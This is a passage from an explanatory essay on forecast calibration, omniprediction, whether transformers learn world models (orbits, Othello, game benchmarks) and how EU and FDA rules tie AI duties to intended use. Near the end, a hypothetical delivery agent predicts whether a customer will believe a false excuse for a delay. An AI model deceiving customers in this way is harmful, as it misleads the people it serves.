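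This example illustrates the problem but proves little against the Brier score, since a forecaster who always said 2 per cent would score better, and anyone with enough data could see that. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) proved in *U-Calibration* that a user can lose by following the forecaster with the better score, which is a more serious problem for the score. Their example is a pair of bets, but the same numbers work equally well for a gardener.

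In a town where frost comes on half of all nights, one forecaster always puts the chance of frost at either 100 or 0 per cent. She is right four times in five, on frosty and mild nights alike. Her Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who says 50 per cent every night, since lower scores are better. A gardener can cover his plants for £10 a night or risk £100 of frost damage. With the constant forecast, he covers them every night, for £10. If he trusts the better forecaster, he covers them on half of all nights, for an average of £5 a night, but on one night in ten frost damages the uncovered plants, which adds an average of £10. His total is £15 a night, £5 more than with the constant forecast.

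Frost comes on 20 per cent of the nights when she rules it out. If she had said 20 and 80 per cent instead, the gardener would have covered the plants every night, and her score would have improved to 0.16. But a neighbour whose covers cost £50 a night benefits from her forecasts as they are, paying £35 a night if he trusts them and £50 if he relies on the constant forecast. Her forecasts are adequate for the neighbour but not for the gardener, and her score of 0.20 doesn't show which of them should use her forecasts.

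Kleinberg and colleagues proved that every proper scoring rule with bounded penalties has the same fault. For any such rule, they construct a forecaster who always claims certainty and errs just often enough to score the same as the constant forecast. They then find a second proper rule, representing a possible user, under which the constant forecast is clearly better.

### What calibration guarantees

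Each user's losses from acting on a forecast define a scoring rule. The rule is proper because, on average, no user can do better than by acting on the true probability. A forecaster who wants to serve every user therefore has to do well under all proper scoring rules at once. Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error of a set of forecasts as the largest regret that any user with bounded stakes could have.

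They proved that this error is at most four times the calibration error if each day's gain or loss lies between −1 and 1. This is because, if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, a user who acts as though the chance were 30 per cent has chosen the best single action for those days, whatever she stands to gain or lose.

The proof covers infinitely many users, but for a yes-or-no event their regret can be bounded by considering only users who act above a single threshold. The gardener, for example, acts whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10 per cent, and the stallholder whenever the chance of rain exceeds 60 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that any bounded proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the rules for these threshold users, apart from a term that doesn't affect regret. The worst regret of any user is therefore at most twice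 the worst regret among threshold users. Events with more outcomes are harder, because a forecaster can be well calibrated about drizzle, storms and dry days, each taken separately, and still cause some user large regret.

Calibration is enough, then, but it isn't necessary. Suppose it rains for 100 days and then stays dry for 100. A forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain on each wet day, and from then on gives the share of wet days so far, which falls from 100 to 50 per cent. She is badly miscalibrated, because she gives rain at least a 50 per cent chance throughout the dry spell and it never rains. A stallholder who trusts her pays £6,000 for the awning on the wet days and £4,020 on the first 67 dry ones. With a constant forecast of 50 per cent, the stallholder would have lost £10,000 to the rain, so the stallholder has almost no regret. Users with any other threshold also have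 almost no regret.

She might still feel cheated, since she could have saved about £4,000 by ignoring every forecast between 60 and 100 per cent. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use this stricter comparison, in which a user may look back and choose the best response to each separate forecast. By that standard, a forecasting procedure is calibrated if and only if no user with bounded stakes has any regret in the long run. Kleinberg and colleagues recognize that stricter kinds of regret matter in games, where an opponent may exploit a player's habits, but see no obvious benefit in them for something like the weather. That seems a little too relaxed, because people will stop listening to a forecaster who promises rain throughout two dry months.

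### How quickly regret shrinks

Average error can shrink faster under the weaker standard, U-calibration, than under calibration. In the worst case, total calibration error over T days grows faster than √T, and with the classic methods it grows roughly as T^(2/3). Kleinberg and colleagues found a method whose U-calibration error grows only as √T. Ignoring constants, the total over a million days is 1,000 for U-calibration with their method and 10,000 for calibration with the classic ones, or 0.001 and 0.01 a day.

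The forecaster picks each forecast at random around the frequency of rain so far. She chooses the amount of randomness so that a user with any threshold for acting acts just as often as if he had run a standard learning algorithm on his own problem. She needs the randomness because her method has to work for any sequence of weather, including one in which it rains exactly when she gives rain less than an even chance.

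A user whose loss changes smoothly with the forecast, as the Brier penalty does, could do much better on his own. If he forecasts the past frequency of rain, his regret grows only as the logarithm of T. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* that the earlier methods do not give him such low regret. Even if it never rains, the method of Kleinberg and colleagues has at least a 12 per cent chance of announcing certain rain on each of roughly the first √T days. Over 10,000 dry days, the chance starts near 50 per cent and falls to 12 per cent by about the hundredth day, which means about 28 such announcements in the first hundred days.

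Frongillo and colleagues add noise that shrinks as the record grows. With yes-or-no outcomes, the noise is about ten times smaller after 10,000 days than after 100. Over T days, their single forecaster achieves regret close to √T for every bounded proper loss and log T for the smooth ones. This is probably close to what a public forecasting service would want, because users who could do better with their own algorithms have no reason to subscribe. The result leaves open whether one forecaster can achieve the best rate for every possible loss.

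### The useless forecaster

All these guarantees are very weak. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one, and another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, as Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Calibeating*. The second forecaster's users do no worse than they would with the best fixed choice, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The stallholder loses £50 a day on average with her forecasts and £30 with the first forecaster's. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can even guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather.

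The Brier score distinguishes the two, at 0 and 0.25. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are on days with the same forecast. The overconfident frost forecaster's 0.20, for example, is 0.04 for calibration plus 0.16 for refinement. Foster and Hart therefore advise people to judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. They also found that forecasters can gain calibration without losing expertise simply by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast.

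Forecasters can sometimes lower their U-calibration error by misreporting probabilities, which is another reason it is safer to use the error to warn users than to pick or pay forecasters. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, showed that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes bring the error almost to zero by exaggerating her uncertainty, while an honest one has an error that grows at least as √T. They proved that any reasonable measure that protects all users creates some conflict between honesty and a low error, though the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary a little at random.

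### When is one source better for everybody?

The Brier score can't settle which of two calibrated forecasters is better for every user. Suppose it rains on 100 days out of 200. Anna forecasts a 0 per cent chance of rain on 40 days, all of them dry, and 62.5 per cent on the other 160. Ben forecasts 25 per cent on half the days and 75 per cent on the other half. Both are calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.1875. A user who can prevent £100 of rain damage by spending £10 a day pays £1,600 if he follows Anna and £2,000 if he follows Ben, because only Anna's forecasts let him skip protection on the 40 dry days. If protection costs £70 a day, he loses £10,000 with Anna, whose forecasts are never high enough to justify buying it, and £9,500 with Ben, because he buys it when Ben forecasts 75 per cent.

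The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such disagreements cannot arise. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can achieve with it any expected losses she could achieve with the other. He proved that this holds whenever someone with only the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise. For questions with two possible answers, such as rain or no rain, he also proved the converse. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he proved that the two conditions are equivalent even for sources with infinitely many possible results.

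A perfect forecaster, for instance, can imitate Ben. On wet days she says 75 per cent three times in four and 25 per cent otherwise, and on dry days she does the reverse. It rains on three quarters of her 75 per cent days, just as it does on Ben's. Every user should therefore prefer her to Ben. But Anna's and Ben's users disagree because neither forecaster can imitate the other.

DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, used the theorem to rank calibrated experts. The perfect forecaster ranks highest and one who only repeats the overall frequency ranks lowest, but many pairs in between cannot be ranked. He also showed that a user may want to hear two forecasters rather than one. In his example, each gives the chance of rain as either 25 or 75 per cent. In 16 typical days they both say 75 per cent on nine, both say 25 per cent on one, and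 disagree on six. It rains whenever they agree and never when they disagree, so a user who hears both can predict the rain perfectly. A user with information of her own may be in the same position, and taking a calibrated forecast at face value can then be much worse than combining it with what she knows.

### Competing with more than a constant

Patients need to know more than how common a disease is overall. One person's chance of being infected may affect whether he should go for a walk or go to work in a nursing home, and which treatments he should get, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) uses examples like these to introduce the omnipredictor, a single predictor that works for every user whose losses belong to a chosen family. After a simple adjustment for those losses, its outputs lead to decisions nearly as good as those of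 the best rule in some chosen class.

A predictor trained for a single loss doesn't serve users whose aims are unknown, because its forecasts can leave out information that another user needs. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of no rain and a 60 per cent chance of between 8 and 10 millimetres, with every amount in that range equally likely. A user who wants to minimise the expected squared error should forecast the mean, 5.4 millimetres, while one who wants to minimise the expected absolute error should forecast the median, about 8.3. A user given only one of these figures can't work out the other.

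The true probabilities would serve every loss, but in general nobody can learn them from data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) explains that the task becomes manageable because the predictions only have to do about as well as the best rule in a restricted class. Gopalan and colleagues achieved this through multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. If it rains on half of winter days and a tenth of summer days, a constant forecast of 30 per cent is calibrated over the year but not in either season. They proved that multicalibrated predictions serve all reasonably well-behaved convex losses, where each further step away from the right answer adds at least as much loss as the one before. Such predictions can fail for other losses, or do worse than rules from a slightly richer class.

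The benchmark matters a great deal. In October 2026, Liu, Luo and Ratliff proved in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* that no forecaster can serve every bounded proper loss if her users compare her with just two simple rules. For losses between 0 and 1, some user's expected regret over T rounds is at least T/12.

An example with two users and a humidity gauge shows the idea of the proof. One forecasting rule is to forecast whatever number the gauge shows, and a second is to add 0.25 to it. The weather is a coin toss, but the readings happen to be higher on every wet day than on any dry day. If it rains when the gauge reads 0.50, all later readings are lower. If a dry day then follows with a reading of 0.45, all readings after that fall between 0.45 and 0.50. In the end, some number separates the wet days from the dry ones. A user who acts when the forecast exceeds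 that number would have made no mistakes with the first rule, and neither would a user with a threshold 0.25 higher who followed the second.

The forecaster has to give them both the same figure. If they act alike, both are wrong on half the days, since nobody can predict a coin toss. If they act differently, one of them is wrong every day. Either way, they average one mistake a day between them, so at least one has regret that never shrinks.

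This result is strong, but it relies on an unusual example. By the end of a month, the readings in the example differ by less than a billionth, and the unlucky users need thresholds of that precision. Earlier work had already shown that one forecaster can serve all bounded proper losses if the rival rules can use only a limited list of figures, such as whole percentages. Liu and colleagues also have a positive result for the mixable losses, a class that includes the Brier score, for which a forecaster can combine several forecasts into one especially efficiently. The table shows how fast regret grows in each case, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

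| Benchmark | Losses to serve | Regret over T days |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant forecast | All bounded proper losses | √T |
| Best constant forecast | Smooth, bounded proper losses | log T |
| Best of a finite set of rules that use context | Any finite list of bounded losses | √T |
| Best of a finite set of rules that use context | All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) |
| Best of two rules that use context | All bounded proper losses | T |

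### What the users must have in common

In the taxi driver's world, only the true model gave exact answers for every value function. The rain forecaster can serve all her users with much less than the truth because they all care about the same yes-or-no event, their stakes are limited, and they compare her with a modest benchmark. If any of these conditions changes, the guarantee weakens or disappears. When a loss of 1 stands for £10 million, an average regret of 0.001 a day is £10,000 a day. For a farmer who needs to know how hard it will rain, a calibrated chance of rain comes with no guarantee.

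The users' decisions must also not affect the outcome being forecast. Regret compares what different decisions would have earned in the same weather, which makes sense for a decision about an awning because an awning doesn't change the weather. The comparison doesn't work for the government that raised inflation to bring down unemployment, because its decision affected unemployment itself. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts of unemployment under the old policy would not have protected it.

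## Do AI systems that predict well carry that success over to new tasks?

Everyone who uses a rain forecast wants to know about rain, but people may use a large AI system for almost anything, including writing programs, planning journeys and marking essays. Developers usually train such a system first on a single task, predicting the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text. They hope that a system can predict well only by learning how the world behind the sequences works, and that this knowledge will help with other tasks too. Researchers have tested this hope in small artificial worlds, where they know the rules and can check what a system has learned.

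### What is a world model?

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes several things AI researchers mean by a world model. Suppose the world is a billiard table. Some researchers count a video generator as a world model if it produces convincing film of balls rolling and colliding. Others mean a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen from the balls' current positions and a proposed shot. Some dynamics models predict the next picture of the table, while latent ones compress the picture into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. A world-action model predicts both the next shot and its result. A language model that has only read about billiards may contain an implicit world model if it can work out what a ball does when it hits the cushion.

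Zhu defines a world model broadly enough to cover all of these, as anything a system has learned about the structure, state or dynamics of an environment that helps it understand, predict or decide. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers who study the insides of neural networks usually use the term more narrowly, for an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the present state, such as where the balls are now. Here the term means what a system has learned, explicitly or implicitly, about how its environment behaves and responds to actions.

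Like Parker, Zhu holds that a model need capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. But Zhu also says the word "world" expresses a wish for knowledge that is useful across many environments and tasks. Satisfying both ideas is hard when nobody knows what the tasks will be.

### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity.

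The researchers simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million of the resulting sequences. Transformers normally work with a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a word. The network had 109 million parameters, very few by current standards. It predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

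The researchers then gave the network a new task. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun depends only on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Researchers trained the network a little further on the true force on our solar system's planets at 1 per cent of the points, then had it predict the force at the rest. It predicted poorly. The examples contained enough information, because a very simple method that only looked up the two most similar cases did well with them when it received the true masses, positions and velocities.

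Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. When a comparison model had learned from the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions. From the transformer's predictions for one group of solar systems, it produced

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

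For another group it produced F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five groups gave five different formulas, and three of them did not contain the distance. Under those three, the pull on a planet would be the same at any distance from its sun, whereas the real pull falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

These formulas are good evidence that no single law lay behind the network's predictions, but they shouldn't be read as laws the network had learned. The program has to return a formula even if the predictions follow no simple pattern, and its choice is then largely an accident. The researchers had also made the task easier by including two of the true forces from each test system in the training data. In a further experiment, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force predictions gave another wrong formula.

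The transformer was excellent at predicting positions, and tests on new orbits would never have revealed a problem. The theorem that competent general agents must encode a model of their world does not apply to this network, because it pursued no goals.

### Testing how a network fills the gaps

Force is only one new task, and the network might have done better at others. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner that sees only a few examples has to fill the gaps between them, and its inductive bias is its tendency to fill them in one way rather than another. A network that has learned how a world works should fill the gaps in a way that is consistent with that world.

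The simplest world the researchers tried is a corridor with up to five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers probe a network trained on such sequences by tossing a coin to label each position 0 or 1. They train the network further on 100 sequences, each labelled by the position where it ends, and then have it label new ones. They do this 100 times, with fresh coin tosses and the original network each time.

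The probe compares the network's answers with one another instead of counting correct labels, because a few examples may fit several answers. It uses two measures. "Respecting state" is high if sequences that end in the same state get the same label. "Distinguishing state" is high if sequences that end in different states often get different labels. A network that labelled everything 0 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them. On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's.

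The researchers also applied the probe to the board game Othello, in which the state is the whole board of 64 squares. The table compares networks that were first trained to predict moves with networks that had no training before the probe. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before.

| | Corridor: respects | Corridor: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
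|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks all predicted moves well. In Othello, about 90 per cent of their top predictions were legal moves, and in the corridor all of them were. The corridor is an easy test, since "stay" is always legal and a program that printed only that would pass. Yet after training on millions of Othello games, the transformer respected the board no better than an untrained one and distinguished boards less well. The LSTM's results in the corridor show that a network can avoid this failure, at least in a very small world.

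The networks seem to have learned something close to what their training required. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong and still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Similarly, the courier's model that confused the two suburbs lost only a distinction that didn't affect her pay.

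That distinction matters when the task changes. Vafa and colleagues gave the Othello networks three new tasks that depend on the whole board, such as identifying which colour has more tiles. Networks with better probe scores did better at all three. Probe scores may therefore help predict how a network will perform on a new task, though this evidence comes from only a few network designs and one game. Gupta and Leslie (2025) found something similar with Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. The more accurately a simple program could read the state of the cube from a network's internal activity, the more the network gained from later training in solving cubes, especially difficult ones.

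### Was the design at fault?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had built it. With all three of the paper's changes, a transformer's internal activity did contain the forces.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the original network represented positions, which it received as bins. An untrained transformer has no information about which bins are close together in space, so it has to learn this from the data. The original network had learned it only roughly. The best linear fit from its internal representation of the bins to their true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in that representation as four blurred clouds. A network that doesn't represent the distance between a planet and its sun accurately can hardly work out the pull between them. Fewer bins would have helped,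 since doubling their number in a simplified version of the problem required slightly more than twice as much data, but Liu and colleagues chose to replace the bins with ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that to predict a whole orbit, the network has to treat its own predictions as new data, so small errors build up, and within 50 steps the predicted planet may have fallen into the sun or flown off into space. Bins limit this buildup because every prediction has to land in one of them. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins did, however much data there was.

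Even then, the network's internal activity did not represent the forces precisely. The last change was to shorten the window, meaning the number of past positions from which the network predicts the next one. In Newton's mechanics, if the steps are short, two positions are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and its position is recorded at time steps of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only the last two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the pull, whereas one that sees the last 100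 can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

Liu and colleagues used linear fits to look for the forces and the ellipse's size and shape in the networks' internal activity. With a window of two, R² was about 0.999 for the forces but only about 0.9 for the ellipse. With a window of 100, it was about 0.9 for the forces and 0.998 for the ellipse.

This reply is convincing about the bins, but it doesn't show that the original problem is solved. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and gave every system a sun of the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. If the sun's mass is unknown, two positions are enough to work out how fast the planet is moving but not how strongly the sun attracts it, so a window of two would no longer be enough. Liu and colleagues also chose that window because they knew the form of Newton's law. It is reasonable to guess that in many worlds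 the future depends mainly on the recent past, but someone studying an unfamiliar world would not know how much of the past to include. Finally, a straight-line reading shows that the network contains information about the forces. Vafa and colleagues had run a more demanding test of whether a network would use such information when it learned a new task.

### Two good predictors

Both of Liu and colleagues' networks predicted orbits well, but the one with the long window, which fitted ellipses, did better because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions hardly changes if one of them is slightly wrong. With only two positions, an error of 0.01 in the earlier one makes the planet's estimated speed slightly wrong, and after 50 steps along a straight line the prediction would be off by 0.5, half the planet's distance from its sun. Someone who chose the network with the better predictions would therefore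 get the less precise account of the forces.

That would be the right choice for an astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be next year. The network with the long window does not have a false model either, since a lone planet does move in an ellipse. But if an engineer uses the same network for a spacecraft that has just fired its engine, most of the 100 positions belong to an orbit the craft has left. Someone who can calculate the sun's pull can add the engine's push and continue predicting. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would cope better with situations outside their training. They also conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. Their own comparison shows more clearly that it is not sufficient than that it is necessary, since the network that represented the forces best was the weaker predictor.

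### Success without a good model, and a good model without success

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied a simpler case, in which systems learn a latent dynamics model and use it to control something such as a pendulum or a cart with a pole balanced on it. They gave each system a list of actions, had its model predict many steps ahead, and compared the predictions with the internal states the system formed from observing what really happened. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards when they learned from camera images, even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps.

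The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the dynamics model alone. Performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply. The removed parts had been compensating for a poor model, but they were trained for one task, so someone reusing the model for a different task would have to do without them. When the systems received exact positions and speeds instead of images, planning with the model alone worked about as well as the full system, so the main difficulty was learning from images, especially judging speed. In a larger version of TD-MPC2 that had learned 30 tasks from exact positions and speeds, there was still no significant correlation between how well it did at a task and how well it predicted.

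An accurate model doesn't guarantee success on a new task either. In 2024 Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in New York to predict each turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. They concluded that the network had not learned anything close to the city's real street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes this. By altering the network's internal activity and observing how its routes changed, the study showed that the network does contain a map of the streets and uses it to navigate. But it navigates unreliably, because identifying which turns are possible is a different task from reaching the destination. In Parker's terms, a user with a good map can fail because of the method, and here the method is another part of the same network.

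### Exploring without a goal

All these tests concern what a network retains from its training. A person in an unfamiliar kitchen looks around, tries the switches and learns enough to cook a meal or notice later that someone has moved the knives. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) test this ability with WorldTest, described in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. A person or an AI system first explores an environment for as long as they like, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. The researchers then set a task in an altered version of the environment, having announced only the type of task beforehand.

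Their benchmark contains 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid, some modelled on video games and others on things like growing plants. Each world comes with three tasks, for a total of 129:

- fill in a hidden part of a scene, by choosing from six options;
- notice when one of the world's rules changes;
- reach a given arrangement of squares.

The researchers recruited 517 people, and 20 of them attempted each task. The human score was 90.2 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best of five AI models from 2025, scored 27.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested later, scored 39.9 per cent, with 55.8 per cent on planning but only 19.8 per cent on noticing changes. In 12 of the 43 worlds, no AI model scored anything on any task.

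The gap is smaller than it looks, because the human score for each task is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, which reflects a good attempt rather than a typical one, while each AI model had a single try. People also saw a moving picture, while the models received lists of colour names. But these differences probably don't explain all of a 50-point gap. The exploration records suggest that differences in how people and models explored also contributed. People often reset a world and then repeated nearly the same actions, as a scientist would to isolate the effect of one change. The models reset much less often, and when they did, their next actions were less similar to their earlier ones. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also tended to keep the rules they had learned even after noticing that the altered world contradicted them.

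### Games with hidden rules

Newer models have done far better in similar games. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids that come with no instructions and no stated goal. People could solve all of them, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Later that year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With one setting, on 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the typical person who completed the level. It wrote itself notes in a private shorthand, recording where objects were and how they interacted. When the software let it carry forward only such notes, and not its hidden reasoning, its best score was 62.7 per cent. The higher score therefore depended on the software as well as the model, but both scores are a very large improvement on those from a few months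 earlier.

Another test, *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), consists of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. For every game, at least one person won on their first attempt. The best AI model in the full comparison, Claude Opus 5, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18, but when the researchers gave it a short description of the rules and the goal, with no advice on tactics, it won 69. The difficulty therefore lay almost entirely in finding out how each game worked. Unlike the taxi network, a model that had a true description of the game could nearly always use it to win.

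Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, got better results by having an AI model write its theory of each game as a computer program. The software around the model runs the program against everything that has happened so far and reports every mismatch. The model can then use the program to search for a plan. The software carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7 to 99.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games of DiG-bench with this method and 19 without it.

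The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using an older model and the ten games that took people the most actions. The full method scored 72.9 per cent. The score fell to 58.8 per cent when the model wrote its theory in prose instead of code, and to 62.3 per cent without the check against past events. It fell furthest, to 52.4 per cent, when the software no longer stopped a plan after a failed prediction. In one game, the model's plan relied on using a refuelling station twice, which was not possible, and the model continued for another 42 actions until it ran out of energy.

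Without the check against past events, an AI model can make its program more adequate for the current level but less adequate for the game as a whole. In another game, the AI model revised its program to fit the current level better. The revised program agreed with only 65 per cent of the game's history, down from 98 per cent, and without the check the model did not detect the drop.

### From small worlds to large systems

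The orbit experiment shows that a network can predict nearly perfectly without having learned the laws behind its data. A developer therefore cannot conclude from accurate prediction alone that a system will cope with other tasks. This is a limit on what the evidence can support, so it applies to large systems too.

The orbit network's failure does not show that large systems lack good world models. That network learned only from positions, while a large language model also learns from textbooks, computer programs and arguments. Gravity plays many different roles in this material, and each role can rule out some false models that the others would allow. The language model has also been trained on statements of Newton's law and can write a program that applies it. It may still apply the law inconsistently, but that would be a different failure from the orbit network's. The probe scores cannot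 be generalized to large systems, because they varied between designs even in a corridor with five positions.

The games suggest another reason for caution about the negative results. Even if a system did not learn a tidy model of some small world in training, it may be able to work one out when it needs to. GPT-6 Astra started with no theory of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games and built one by acting and taking notes. The inductive bias probe was not designed to measure this ability.

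But the favourable results have limits too. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. Players also learn the result of each action at once, and their mistakes do no lasting harm. The most valuable part of Zeng and colleagues' method, stopping at the first failed prediction, depends on these conditions. If an AI system recommends a drug, a side effect may not appear for months, and by then doctors may have prescribed the drug to many other patients.

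Probing a deployed system in the same way is also harder in practice. Vafa and colleagues could list every position in the corridor and knew the true state of every Othello board, but nobody has a complete list of states for a system that gives medical or legal advice. They also acknowledge that a researcher has to supply the world model that the probe tests for. A low score may mean that the network has organised its knowledge in a way the researcher didn't think to look for. Researchers can run the probe on small parts of a deployed system's knowledge where they do know the answers, such as a board game or a street map. In Parker's terms this is an indirect test, and someone still has to argue that a system that keeps track of an Othello board will also keep track of a patient's condition.

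## What should be asked of an AI's world model when its uses cannot be listed?

A hospital that buys an AI system to summarise patients' notes can first test it on a sample of notes, but a company that sells a general assistant to millions of people has no list of uses to sample from. Regulators and researchers have suggested four ways to deal with this: fix the use in advance, train the system to estimate what is true whatever the use, claim only that its world model leaves out no danger, or look inside the system to find out what it has learned.

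### Fixing the use in advance

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, ties its heaviest duties to a product's "intended purpose". According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, this means the use the provider has in mind for a system and the circumstances in which people are supposed to use it. A company that sells a program for sorting job applications has to meet strict requirements, but one that sells much the same program for sorting customers' complaints does not. If an employer then uses the complaints program to sort job applications, the employer takes over the provider's duties. The idea of intended purpose comes from product safety law, and it suits a product with one known use, such as a toaster, better than one with many possible uses, such as ChatGPT.

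The Act therefore has separate rules for a "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission explains that such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker markets it. The developer has to document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, but nobody has to show that it is accurate, or adequate for any particular purpose. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Estimating either requires some idea of what people will do with the model, so these developers have to imagine harmful uses even though they don't have to list useful ones.

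The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, were due to follow in August 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. So at the end of 2026, the duties on models without a stated purpose are in force before the main duties that depend on a stated purpose.

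The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on the use even more directly. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and its recommendations are not binding. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues New Recommendations on Use of AI for Medical Devices* describes the guidance's seven steps. A company first defines the question it wants to answer and then the "context of use", the model's role in answering it. The last step is to determine whether the model is adequate for that context, which is very nearly Parker's standard.

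Suppose a drug occasionally causes a dangerous reaction, and a company wants an AI model to identify which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If the model alone decides, a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable for this use. It needs less if a doctor also examines each participant. If its evidence is too weak, the company can collect more, give the model a smaller role, or use it in a narrower context, perhaps only for participants under 65.

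This is a sensible way to handle a model whose owner controls its use. It works less well for an AI agent, which chooses many of the uses of its world model itself. Suppose a firm approves a system only to arrange deliveries. The system may have to predict whether an old bridge will bear a loaded lorry, or whether a customer will believe a false excuse for a delay. The firm never listed these uses, and a longer list would not help much, because people give such systems goals partly to avoid specifying the steps.

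### Estimating what is true

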